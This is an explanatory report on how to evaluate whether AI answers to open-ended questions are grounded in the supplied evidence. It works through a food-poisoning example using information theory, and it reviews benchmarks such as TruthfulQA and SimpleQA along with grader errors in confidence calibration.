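# Evaluating the trustworthiness of AI answers to open-ended questions

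## Open-ended questions, evidence and graders

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. People use these programs to look up facts and for harder work, such as reading a pile of reports and explaining what happened. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test the programs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer that somebody has written down. Many of the questions people ask have no single right answer, or have one that nobody knows, and the reader still has to decide whether to rely on the reply.

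### Three kinds of question

"What is the capital of France?" has one correct answer. Any reply other than Paris is wrong, and a very simple program can tell.

"Name three cities in Europe" has many correct answers. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, use it as an example of a question whose correct answers can look nothing like the one stored with it. Rome, Oslo and Lisbon is as good a reply as Vienna, Riga and Athens. A list of two cities is too short, and a list that includes Cairo contains an error. A grader needs only an atlas to check an answer and doesn't have to weigh competing considerations.

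The question "Why did the programme fail?" is harder. Suppose a city pays for two years of after-school tutoring and the pupils' test scores do not change. An official gives a model the attendance register, the accounts and a survey of the tutors, and asks for the reason. The accounts show that the money arrived on time, which rules out late funding. The register shows that most pupils came to fewer than half of the sessions, so poor attendance is a likely cause. The survey suggests that the tutors had little training, but none of the documents show how much that mattered. Several explanations remain, some more likely than others, and more than one may be true. The subject here is questions like this one, where a good answer depends on weighing evidence.

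An open-ended question can have several acceptable answers, so the term covers both the cities and the tutoring examples. *MinosEval* (2025) contrasts open-ended questions, which need longer answers and complex reasoning, with questions that have brief, predefined answers, such as multiple choice. Length is a poor guide, though, because one sentence can explain why a programme failed, and an answer that only needs to name a capital can run to a page. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had three annotators judge whether each query could reasonably allow several different, "similarly valid" answers, and a majority agreed for 89% of the queries. That test fits the cities example exactly, but it fits the tutoring example less well because the evidence makes some of the candidate answers better than others.

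### What makes an answer trustworthy

In this report, an answer is trustworthy when the supplied evidence (the documents, data or passages it should rest on) gives sufficient grounds for every statement in it, at the strength and level of detail stated. A trustworthy answer also narrows the possibilities as far as that evidence allows. Trustworthiness therefore depends on the evidence as well as the answer. For example, "The programme failed mainly because pupils stayed away" may be trustworthy from someone who has the attendance register and other documents that rule out other causes, but it is a guess from someone who has no documents.

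Truth is a different property from groundedness. If a clerk had filled in the register carelessly and the pupils had attended, an answer blaming attendance could be well grounded and false. A model that had read nothing might blame the tutors' training and happen to be right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also separates the two, noting that a response can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect if the source is wrong or the model has misinterpreted it. (Under the definition used here, an answer that misreads its source isn't grounded, so a grounded answer is false only when the source is wrong.) *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a practical example, a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to answer only from a set of articles it considers authoritative. The survey calls this "grounding" and uses "factuality" for agreement with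 commonly accepted world knowledge.

Philosophers use a lottery example to show how a true belief can have the wrong sort of support. Someone who concludes from the odds that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that they still don't know it has lost, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know if they had read the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard applies the point to sources of information. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100, but nearly fails on every jump, is statistically reliable but not safe enough to trust with your life. He holds that generative AI is similar, because it is mostly accurate but liable to fabricate with little warning.

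Pritchard's verdict is about AI as a source, and it still allows individual answers to be judged one at a time. He allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of AI if they combine its output with independent support. A reader can check whether the documents support a given answer, though it is difficult to measure from outside how easily that answer could have been wrong.

An answer's trustworthiness also doesn't depend on whether anybody trusts it. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a quality of the thing trusted. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) also separates the two, and raises the possibility that the wide adoption of ChatGPT means people already trust such models too much. This excess trust may not correct itself. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes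 how an early, mediocre tool could win users before better ones exist and then keep them, partly by promoting itself, so a survey of those users would find high trust despite the tool's mediocre quality.

Much of the literature uses the word far more broadly. *TrustLLM*, a large 2024 study by Sun, Huang and colleagues, reviewed 600 papers and identified eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tested 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets. Some of those tests have nothing to do with the grounds for an answer. For example, one checked whether models leak personal information from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A model could pass that test and still blame late funding for the failure of the tutoring programme.

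*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024) uses "trustworthiness" in a sense closer to the one used here. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents and the model answers from them. The study required the model to cite supporting documents for each statement and to refuse when the documents were not sufficient. The rule for sufficiency was generous, since a question counted as answerable if the documents established at least one of the claims in the stored correct answer. The scheme also has only two correct outcomes, an answer or a refusal, whereas the tutoring papers require something in between because they exclude one cause, favour another and leave a third undecided.

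### Proposals for wider standards

Some recent writers want tests that go well beyond citations. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and so shape what people come to know. They propose that such a system should have three properties.

- **Competence** includes the ability to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists.
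- **Falsifiability** means that people can inspect the system's reasoning and prove its claims wrong. On request the system should lay out its evidence, the weight it gave to conflicting items, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Virtuous behaviour** covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and a readiness to revise.

Falsifiability comes closest to the relation between answer and evidence, but it is hard to obtain. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible justification for an output that was already fixed. An official who asks the model why it blamed attendance may therefore get a good explanation that played no part in the answer.

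Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of "epistemic virtue", or good conduct in matters of knowledge, with regular rankings of the major AI systems. The properties tested would include calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events occur, and resistance to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A "flip test" would measure bias by swapping the names of the organisations in two otherwise identical scenarios and checking whether the verdict changes. For what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", a program would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and score each against the sources. The clarity test would penalise hedging that obscures what an answer is claiming, which matters here because "many factors contributed" is a safe reply to nearly any question about a failed programme.

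Neither proposal comes with test results, and Forethought's later essay describes an obstacle to getting them. A tester can score forecasts by whether they come true, but will find it much harder to tell whether a conceptual explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied the reader. Scoring such answers requires something to compare them with.

### The parts of an evaluation

In an evaluation, a tester gives a model a question, usually along with evidence, and the model returns a response. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then scores the response. The score may be a pass or fail, or a number of points. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often ask the same question several times.

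Some tests supply no evidence, so the model has to rely on parametric knowledge. This is what it learned in training and holds in its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. A model can still draw on this knowledge when a test does supply documents. Asked about the tutoring programme, for example, it may add that such schemes often suffer from high staff turnover. That may well be true in general, but if the city's papers contain nothing about turnover, they give no grounds for offering it as a cause in this case.

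Code, human experts and language models have different strengths as graders. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams by the AI developer Anthropic, describes ordinary code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used as a grader, called a judge, can score free text at scale, though its verdicts may differ from one run to the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" and "autograder" for such a model. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and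 warns that the decision to automate can push them towards measuring what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to measure.

### What the grader compares the response with

The oldest and simplest basis for grading is a reference answer stored with the question. One part of the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests from Google, works this way. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) collected questions that reflect the interests of many users and kept 2,104 hard ones, each about a single fact. They confirmed that Wikipedia contains the answers and had models respond using only the knowledge stored in their parameters.

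Comparing a response with a reference answer takes some care even in easy cases, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. Yotkova and colleagues took pairs of answers of unequal quality and counted how often a scoring method ranked the better one higher. BLEU, an established measure that counts shared words and phrases, did so for 51.6% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Their own method, which rewrites the reference and the response as full statements and estimates how far each implies the other, did so for 77.7%. Even a better comparison method relies on the reference answer someone chose, which for the tutoring question would be one person's reading of the papers.

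A rubric gives the grader a list of criteria in place of a model answer. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Cheng and colleagues use rubrics for questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts and label some as essential, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the rubric, the image or common knowledge. One question showed a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and when it was introduced. The response identified the locomotive but gave the wrong year, so it covered only one of the two essential facts and failed. Another response, about a painted mural, covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white, while the rubric listed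 it as black.

A rubric can therefore give credit for part of an answer and accept many wordings. For the tutoring question, it might award points for excluding late funding and deduct points for naming a single cause with certainty. However, a sound explanation gets no points if the rubric's writers didn't think of it.

The grader can also check whether the supplied documents support the response. Cheng and colleagues do this in the Grounding part of their suite, where the model writes a long response based on a given document. This method doesn't require anyone to decide the right answer beforehand, and it makes the comparison required by the definition of trustworthiness.

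Which model looks better can depend on whether the test has them answer from memory or from a document. In results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on questions answered from memory and 36.2% on grounding in a document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Both models are now old. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little. The reversed ranking matters more, because a tester who knew only the scores from memory would have picked the weaker model for work with documents.

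A response needs more than support from the documents, since it can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the survey of the tutors. For AI systems that do research, Anthropic suggests checking both that sources support the claims and that the response includes certain key facts, and the second check again requires a rubric. Anthropic also advises using test questions on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The tutoring question seems to fail that standard, because two experts could easily disagree about how much the training mattered. They would probably agree, though, that the accounts rule out late funding and that the papers do not settle the question of training, so a grader can check a response against those two points.

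## How evidence narrows the possible answers

The papers on the tutoring programme ruled out one cause and made another more likely, but nobody could have counted the possible causes beforehand. It is easier to measure how far evidence narrows the possible answers in an inquiry with a fixed list of suspects.

### A wedding with sixteen dishes

Many guests fall ill after a wedding, and a health inspector asks a model which dish caused it. The caterer served twelve dishes at a sit-down dinner and four more on a late buffet: chicken salad, rice, smoked salmon and potato salad. We assume for now that exactly one dish caused the illness, and that all sixteen are equally likely before anyone reads the evidence. The inspector supplies three documents.

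- Document 1 is a guest list with notes on who fell ill. All the sick guests had eaten from the buffet, and the guests who left after the dinner stayed well. The cause must be one of the four buffet dishes.
- Document 2 is a laboratory report on the leftovers. It clears the smoked salmon and the potato salad.
- Document 3 is a survey of what each guest ate. Its results are three times as probable if the chicken salad was the cause as they are if the rice was.

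The chicken salad and the rice were level before the survey, so it leaves them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Here are five answers the model might give:

- A: "The chicken salad."
- B: "The chicken salad or the rice, and the chicken salad is likelier."
- C: "Something on the buffet."
- D: The chicken salad, together with four accurate background facts from the documents (the date of the wedding, the number of guests, the caterer's name and the hour the buffet opened). It does not mention the rice.
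- E: "No conclusion is possible."

B is the warranted answer, the one that narrows the possibilities as far as the documents allow and no further. To explain exactly why, we need an account of what a question means and a way to measure how much of it the evidence has settled.

### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

The logician Charles Hamblin argued in 1958 that understanding a question means knowing which replies would properly answer it, as van Rooij (2009) recounts in *Comparing Questions and Answers*. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) made this idea precise in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. They treat a question as a partition of all the ways the world might be, dividing them into cells that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Two possible situations belong to the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. The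 inspector's question has sixteen cells, one for each dish. The weather on the day can vary within a cell because it does not affect the answer.

A complete answer leaves one cell, while a partial answer removes at least one but may leave several. Van Rooij illustrates this by asking which of two people, John and Mary, are sick. The question has four cells: both, neither, only John and only Mary. "At least John is sick" removes two of them, and "At least one of them is sick" removes only the cell in which neither is sick.

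By Groenendijk and Stokhof's standard, "At least John is sick" is the better reply because it removes that cell and one more. When two answers leave the same cells, the one with less surplus content ranks higher, so "John is sick" ranks above "John is sick, and it is warm in Africa". The background facts in answer D are accurate but surplus in this sense, because they don't remove any dish from the possible answers.

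In the same paper, Groenendijk and Stokhof hold that a speaker answers correctly if she believes that her answer is a good one and that she has no better one available. If a complete answer would be too strong for her to give honestly, she can join several complete answers with "or", as B does. Because this standard depends on the speaker's beliefs, someone convinced for no good reason that the rice was bad could meet it by blaming the rice. A test of trustworthiness has to use the supplied evidence instead of the speaker's beliefs.

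Some useful replies rule out none of the possible answers. "If the rice stayed hot all evening, it was the chicken salad" doesn't rule out either dish, but it gives the inspector a reason to ask whether the rice stayed hot, which the kitchen staff may be able to answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this an indirect answer. They admit that their account of partial answers doesn't cover it when only two possible answers remain, because ruling out either one would settle the question.

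The survey raises the same difficulty because it favours one dish without ruling out the other. Van Rooij gives the example of the question "Will John come?" and the reply "Most probably not", which rules out neither possibility but is plainly relevant. To account for this relevance, he adds probabilities to the cells.

### Measuring the narrowing in bits

The unit of measurement comes from telecommunications. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon measured the information produced by a choice among equally likely messages as the logarithm of their number, an idea he credited to the engineer Ralph Hartley. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to decide between two equal possibilities. For evidence that removes some candidates and leaves the rest equally likely, the information is:

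information = log₂(candidates before ÷ candidates after)

Document 1 narrows sixteen dishes to four, which gives log₂(16 ÷ 4), or 2 bits, of information. Document 2 narrows four to two, which gives 1 more bit. Because the measure is logarithmic, these amounts add up to the 3 bits (log₂ 8) gained by going straight from sixteen dishes to two. Shannon thought adding information this way matched intuition, since people feel that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one.

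Shannon studied how to transmit messages and treated their meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. According to a letter that the linguist Kai von Fintel (2003) published on his blog, Hamblin's doctoral thesis criticised Shannon's theory for this omission and proposed a semantics of questions. In 1953, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap applied the logarithmic measure to the content of statements, and van Rooij builds on their work to compare questions and answers.

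Counting candidates works only while they are equally likely. After the survey they are not, and the measure has to become an average. A candidate with probability p contributes log₂(1 ÷ p) bits, weighted by p, and the sum over all the candidates is the entropy:

entropy = sum of p × log₂(1 ÷ p)

When n candidates are equally likely, this average equals log₂ n, which matches the simple count. For the chicken salad and the rice, it is (0.75 × 0.415) + (0.25 × 2), or about 0.81 bits. Van Rooij gets the same figure for a biased coin that lands heads three times in four.

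| Evidence read so far | Dishes still possible | Bits of uncertainty left | Bits removed by the latest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16, equally likely | 4 | |
| Document 1 | 4, equally likely | 2 | 2 |
| Documents 1 and 2 | 2, equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| Documents 1, 2 and 3 | 2, at 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The three documents remove 3.19 of the original 4 bits. The survey's share is not larger, even though it produces a clear favourite, because an inspector who always blamed a favourite with these odds would be wrong one time in four.

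### What makes an answer warranted

An answer is warranted if it excludes every candidate that the evidence rules out, keeps all the others, and ranks them by how strongly the evidence supports them. Answer B does all three. Answers A and D leave out the rice, which nothing in the documents rules out. Answer C keeps two dishes that the laboratory cleared, and answer E does not use the documents.

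B does not give the odds, and "three times as likely" would be more informative than "likelier". The definition requires only a ranking because real documents rarely provide odds as clear as these. When they do, an answer that includes the odds is better.

Evidence that "rules out" an answer hardly ever reduces its probability to exactly zero, because a laboratory can miss a germ and guests forget what they ate. If the survey had favoured the chicken salad by 99 to 1, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty would remain, and most people would be content with answer A. How unlikely the rice must be before the answer can omit it depends on how serious a mistake would be, not on the mathematics alone. An inspector who is about to prosecute the supplier of the chicken should want a stricter threshold than one who is deciding which leftovers to throw away. A tester has to fix the threshold before grading,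 or two graders who agree about the evidence may still disagree about the answer.

### Disputed starting points

The 0.75 depends on treating the two dishes as equally likely causes before the survey. An epidemiologist who knows how often warm rice causes food poisoning might have considered the rice three times as likely as the chicken salad. After the survey, she would consider the two dishes equally likely.

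The same document that lowered the inspector's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.81 therefore raises hers from 0.81 bits to 1. Van Rooij, writing as van Rooy, notes in *Utility, informativity and protocols* that new information can have a negative value on this measure when it makes the probabilities more even. The value is never negative when averaged over all the answers a question might receive, but a single answer can leave a reasonable person less sure than before. A grader that gave credit for every bit of uncertainty removed would penalise a model for taking such evidence seriously.

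Van Rooij also points out that the amount of information always depends on a particular set of probabilities, which may be one person's beliefs. In the wedding case, the inspector and the epidemiologist agree on which dishes remain but rank them differently. The last part of answer B is justified only under the inspector's assumption. A response could satisfy both readers by stating that the survey favours the chicken salad three to one, which is true whatever they believed beforehand.

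### Explanations that nobody can list in advance

Unlike the inspector's question, "Why did the guests fall ill?" doesn't come with a list of possible answers. The refrigerator may have failed, a cook may not have washed his hands, the delivery may have sat in the sun, and somebody can always think of another explanation. Theorists disagree about whether every question has a definite set of answers, according to the entry *Questions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

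The entry describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a why-question is definite only once the asker has specified a contrast class, the set of alternatives to the fact that needs explaining. If the inspector asks why these guests fell ill when others at the same wedding did not, the buffet is a good answer. It is a poor answer if she asks why they fell ill when the caterer had served the same buffet safely a week earlier, because she needs to know what had changed.

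Some contrasts have no explanation. In van Fraassen's example, only some people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis. If chance alone determines which ones, nothing explains why John developed it and nine other untreated patients did not, but his syphilis explains why he developed it and two people without syphilis did not. A model that offered a reason for the first contrast would be overclaiming, however plausible the reason sounded.

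A contrast class shows what sort of explanation the asker wants, but it doesn't provide a complete list of possible explanations. Without that list, the number of bits means little, because anyone can raise the starting count by splitting "the refrigerator failed" into "the power went off" and "somebody left the door open". The definition of a warranted answer remains more useful than the measure, because a grader can still check whether a response drops an explanation that the documents allow or keeps one that they rule out. But the grader can't confirm that nobody has overlooked an explanation.

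### Candidates that overlap

A shared serving spoon could have carried germs from the chicken salad to the rice. Both answers could then be true, but the answers in a partition must be mutually exclusive. One remedy is to divide the possibilities again into the chicken salad alone, the rice alone, and both. B remains warranted if its "or" allows for both, though it would be clearer to say so. Sixteen dishes can be contaminated in 65,535 combinations, so if all were equally likely, the inquiry would begin with almost 16 bits of uncertainty instead of 4.

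This remedy fails for some questions. Suppose that two of three dishes are contaminated, and the inspector needs to find one contaminated dish to send to a laboratory. Either "the chicken salad is contaminated" or "the rice is contaminated" would be enough for her, and both can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an abstract case of this form to explain the appeal of inquisitive semantics, a newer theory that counts any response as an answer if it resolves the issue the question raises. Similarly, Rome, Oslo and Lisbon resolve the request for three European cities without excluding Vienna. A warranted answer to such a question need not mention every candidate the evidence leaves open, only as many as the asker needs, provided that the evidence establishes each one.

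### Questions with a false premise

The question "Which dish made the guests ill?" presupposes that a dish did. If they instead caught a stomach virus from another guest in the buffet queue, all sixteen answers are false. The right reply is then to deny the presupposition. Logicians call this a corrective answer, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

A calculation that includes only the sixteen dishes can't identify the virus as the cause, because the dishes' probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the evidence shows. The inspector can avoid this by adding a candidate for "none of the dishes". If she still gives that candidate one chance in ten after reading the documents, and divides the rest between the chicken salad and the rice in the same proportion as before, the remaining uncertainty rises from 0.81 bits to 1.20. A warranted answer would then mention that the cause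 may not be a dish. If a further document showed that several waiters who ate nothing had the same illness, the warranted answer might be that none of the dishes caused it.

### An early test that scored informativeness

Replies like E are always safe because they contain no claim about the cause that could turn out false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) addresses this problem by scoring informativeness separately from truth. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, are ones that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-3, are now only of historical interest, but the scoring scheme is still instructive.

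Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. They acknowledge that a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this rule. They therefore also asked whether the answer was informative, which they defined as "providing information that reduces uncertainty raised by the question". This is close to what narrowing means here.

In practice the criterion was looser. Graders gave each answer a label with a fixed score: 1.0 for a full answer, 0.7 for a partial one, 0.5 for a related one and 0.2 for a vague one. "No comment" earned 0.1 if the question was answerable and 1.0 if it was not. For the headline results, Lin and colleagues converted these scores to a yes or no with a cut-off at 0.5. One of their sample answers, to a question about swallowing watermelon seeds, falsely states that the seeds are poisonous, but it scores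 0.7 for informativeness as a partial answer. Another names the winner of the 2016 American presidential election when the question is about 2024. It scores 0.5 as a related answer, although it rules out none of the candidates.

Scoring truth and informativeness separately showed that a model can raise its truth score by giving answers that say little. With its default instructions, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 18%. Lin and colleagues then gave it instructions that included replying "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The share of true answers rose to 58%, the best result of any model they tested, but the share that were both true and informative rose only to 21%, so most of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from answers that told the reader little or nothing. The person who served as the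 human baseline gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

TruthfulQA supplied no documents, so Lin and colleagues checked whether answers were true, not whether a model had grounds for giving them. Suppose the inspector's question had been in the benchmark and the chicken salad really was to blame. Answer A would have earned at least 0.9 for informativeness and full marks for truth. Answer B would probably have received the labels for qualified answers, which carry 0.7 and 0.8. Both would have passed the cut-off, but Answer A, a lucky guess, would have had higher detailed scores than Answer B, which the evidence supports.

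## Why benchmarks with one correct answer miss trustworthiness

TruthfulQA gave some credit to qualified answers. Many benchmarks give none, because they count a response as right only if it matches a single reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example, OpenAI's SimpleQA. It has 4,326 short factual questions, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

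A response is correct if it contains the full reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect. A response that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted.

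Suppose the health inspector eventually learns which dish made the wedding guests ill, and somebody turns her question into a benchmark item. Under SimpleQA's rules, the five answers would most likely receive these grades:

| Answer | If the key is "chicken salad" | If the key is "rice" |
|---|---|---|
| A: the chicken salad | Correct | Incorrect |
| B: the chicken salad or the rice, the first likelier | Incorrect | Incorrect |
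| C: something on the buffet | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| D: the chicken salad, with background facts | Correct | Incorrect |
| E: no conclusion is possible | Not attempted | Not attempted |

If the answer key is "chicken salad", A scores higher than B, even though B is the answer the evidence supports. B would be marked wrong whichever dish was to blame, because it names two dishes and the key allows only one.

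Every question in SimpleQA must have a single correct answer. Its writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Wei and colleagues present the test only as a measure of short factual answers. Scores on such tests don't show that a model's answers to open-ended questions are trustworthy, for three reasons: a response can match the answer key without using the evidence, a well-supported response can fail to match it, and right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

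### Correct answers that owe nothing to the evidence

A language model can sometimes pick the right answer on a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option from the list of options alone. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, compared with 50% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options, it was right 41% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Wrong options apparently differ from right ones in ways a model can learn.

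Those figures measure what a model can do when trained to use the shortcut, not what ordinary models do. Without the extra training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, and a model that sees the question may not use the shortcut at all. But scores did fall by more than 20% when Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and had models write their own answers. The models' ranking also changed, so the format can affect which model a buyer would choose.

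The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give two reasons in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Open-ended questions are closer to the way people use chat systems, and they stop a model from reaching the right option by ruling out the wrong ones.

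Even without answer options, a model can answer from what it learned in training instead of from the supplied evidence. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, measured answer quality and use of evidence separately. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions with the help of a knowledge graph, a database of three-part facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Each response received two scores between 0 and 1. Answer F1 measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the answer key. Evidence faithfulness is the share of the facts cited in the response that appear among the supplied facts.

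In one experiment, Canedo replaced the facts supplied with each question with facts for an unrelated question, and also let the models use their own knowledge. Answer F1 was still 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without help, but only 0.006 on questions that it could not. A benchmark that checked only whether answers matched the reference answer would have credited the first group, although the supplied evidence was irrelevant to them.

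The two scores also diverged when Canedo gave the models the right facts, in seven notations. Turtle, one of these notations, had the highest answer F1 (0.589) and the lowest faithfulness (0.796). A plain table had almost the same answer F1 and a faithfulness of 0.907. Telling the models to cite their evidence before answering raised faithfulness by 0.028 and lowered answer F1 by 0.021. The differences are modest, and this kind of faithfulness is a weak requirement, since a response can cite a real fact that has no bearing on its answer. Still, a tester with only the answer scores would have had no reason to prefer the table to Turtle.

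A tester might try to fix this by asking about things no model could have learned, such as a private wedding. Canedo's figure of 0.006 supports this approach, because the models' answers almost never matched the key when neither memory nor the supplied facts could help them. With unfamiliar material, a high match rate is good evidence that a model has read the documents, but it doesn't show that the model concluded only what the documents support. A model that reads all three wedding documents and always names the favourite will match the key three times in four, and each time it will have ruled out the rice without grounds.

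### Sound answers that fail to match

The second premise concerns good answers that are marked wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) collected short answers from two language models to questions in three established sets and had people check the facts. They then applied exact match, the strictest kind of grading, in which a program accepts a response only if its wording matches a stored answer after minor tidying. Exact match rejected 48 (42%) of the 115 answers that the people judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong.

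Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases of the key. Others were rejected because the key was incomplete or partly wrong. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the key gave only the end. A looser program, which accepts any response containing the key, cut the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19 but accepted two of the wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues found the same problem in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five older systems, labeled by whether they agree with the stored references. In the sample they drew, they estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of the answers marked correct were factually wrong.

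Careful construction reduces such errors. For SimpleQA, two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which they agreed. Wei and colleagues still estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty. One had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, to deal with wrong labels, duplicates and an uneven spread of topics.

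### How wrong labels select the wrong confidence rule

Feng and colleagues show that grading errors can reverse a decision because they affect some scores more than others. Many applications ask a model how likely its answer is to be correct, and show the answer only if that confidence is high enough. Since this stated confidence is often inaccurate, developers may adjust it with a formula. They can compare Brier scores to decide whether to adjust it and which formula to use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

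In one case from the study, the model gave a correct answer in words that did not match the key. Its stated confidence was 1.00, and an adjustment formula reduced this to 0.72. The squared gaps depend on whose label the developer uses:

| Label | Squared gap at 0.72 (adjusted) | Squared gap at 1.00 (stated) | Lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct (1) | 0.0784 | 0 | Stated confidence |
| Exact match: wrong (0) | 0.5184 | 1 | Adjusted confidence |

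With the human label, the adjusted figure is worse by 0.0784. With the exact-match label, it is better by 0.4816. The error has therefore moved the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the adjustment. Feng and colleagues derive a general formula for this movement:

change in (score of rule 1 − score of rule 2) = −2 × (confidence under rule 1 − confidence under rule 2) × (grader's label − true label)

Here that is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1), or −0.56. The change over a whole test is the average of the changes for the individual answers. An answer adds nothing if the two rules give it the same confidence. When a grader's only mistake is to mark correct answers wrong, as it was for exact match, each error favours whichever rule was less confident, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling out.

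On the 141 answers in the pilot study, the rules selected using exact match scored 0.239 Brier points better than the stated confidence under exact match, but 0.103 points worse under human labels. If an application showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, switching from the stated confidence to these rules would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers and only 7.8 more wrong ones for every 100 answers. It would have withheld the correct answer in the example, because 0.72 is below the cut-off.

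The reversal is less certain than the missed answers. When Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on new questions, the stated confidence again came out ahead under the human labels, but by only 0.017, and the margin of error included zero. The formula is exact either way, so the open question is how often real errors are large enough to change the choice.

### What better matching repairs

One objection is that exact match is crude and a language model can recognise a paraphrase. Results from Chandak and colleagues support this. They gave a model the question, the reference answer and a free-form response, and asked only whether the two answers matched. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On mathematics problems, even a very small matching model scored 0.97 against a reliable rule-based check, while multiple-choice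 grading of the same problems scored 0.26. On science and exam questions, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

To obtain those results, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to have one correct answer without the options, and this removed more than half of the questions. They say plainly that their findings do not extend to questions with several correct answers. (A judge may also override the key with its own opinion, a problem for the later discussion of graders.)

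Better matching doesn't make up for correct answers missing from the answer key either. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were marked incorrect in EVOUNA but that people judged correct. Language models given only the reference answers gave these 26 average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1. Models also given facts retrieved from other sources gave them average scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

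Feng and colleagues therefore built FactForm, a grader that can also credit correct answers missing from the references. It first searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the response can't influence the search, and writes a short note on what it finds. A language model then fills in a form recording whether the response commits to one answer, whether that answer matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports it. A program converts the form into a score. In a test on 384 new answers, FactForm's error, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight established graders. Nearly all of the improvement came from correct answers that didn't match a reference. For answers that did match, simply asking a model whether they matched worked better.

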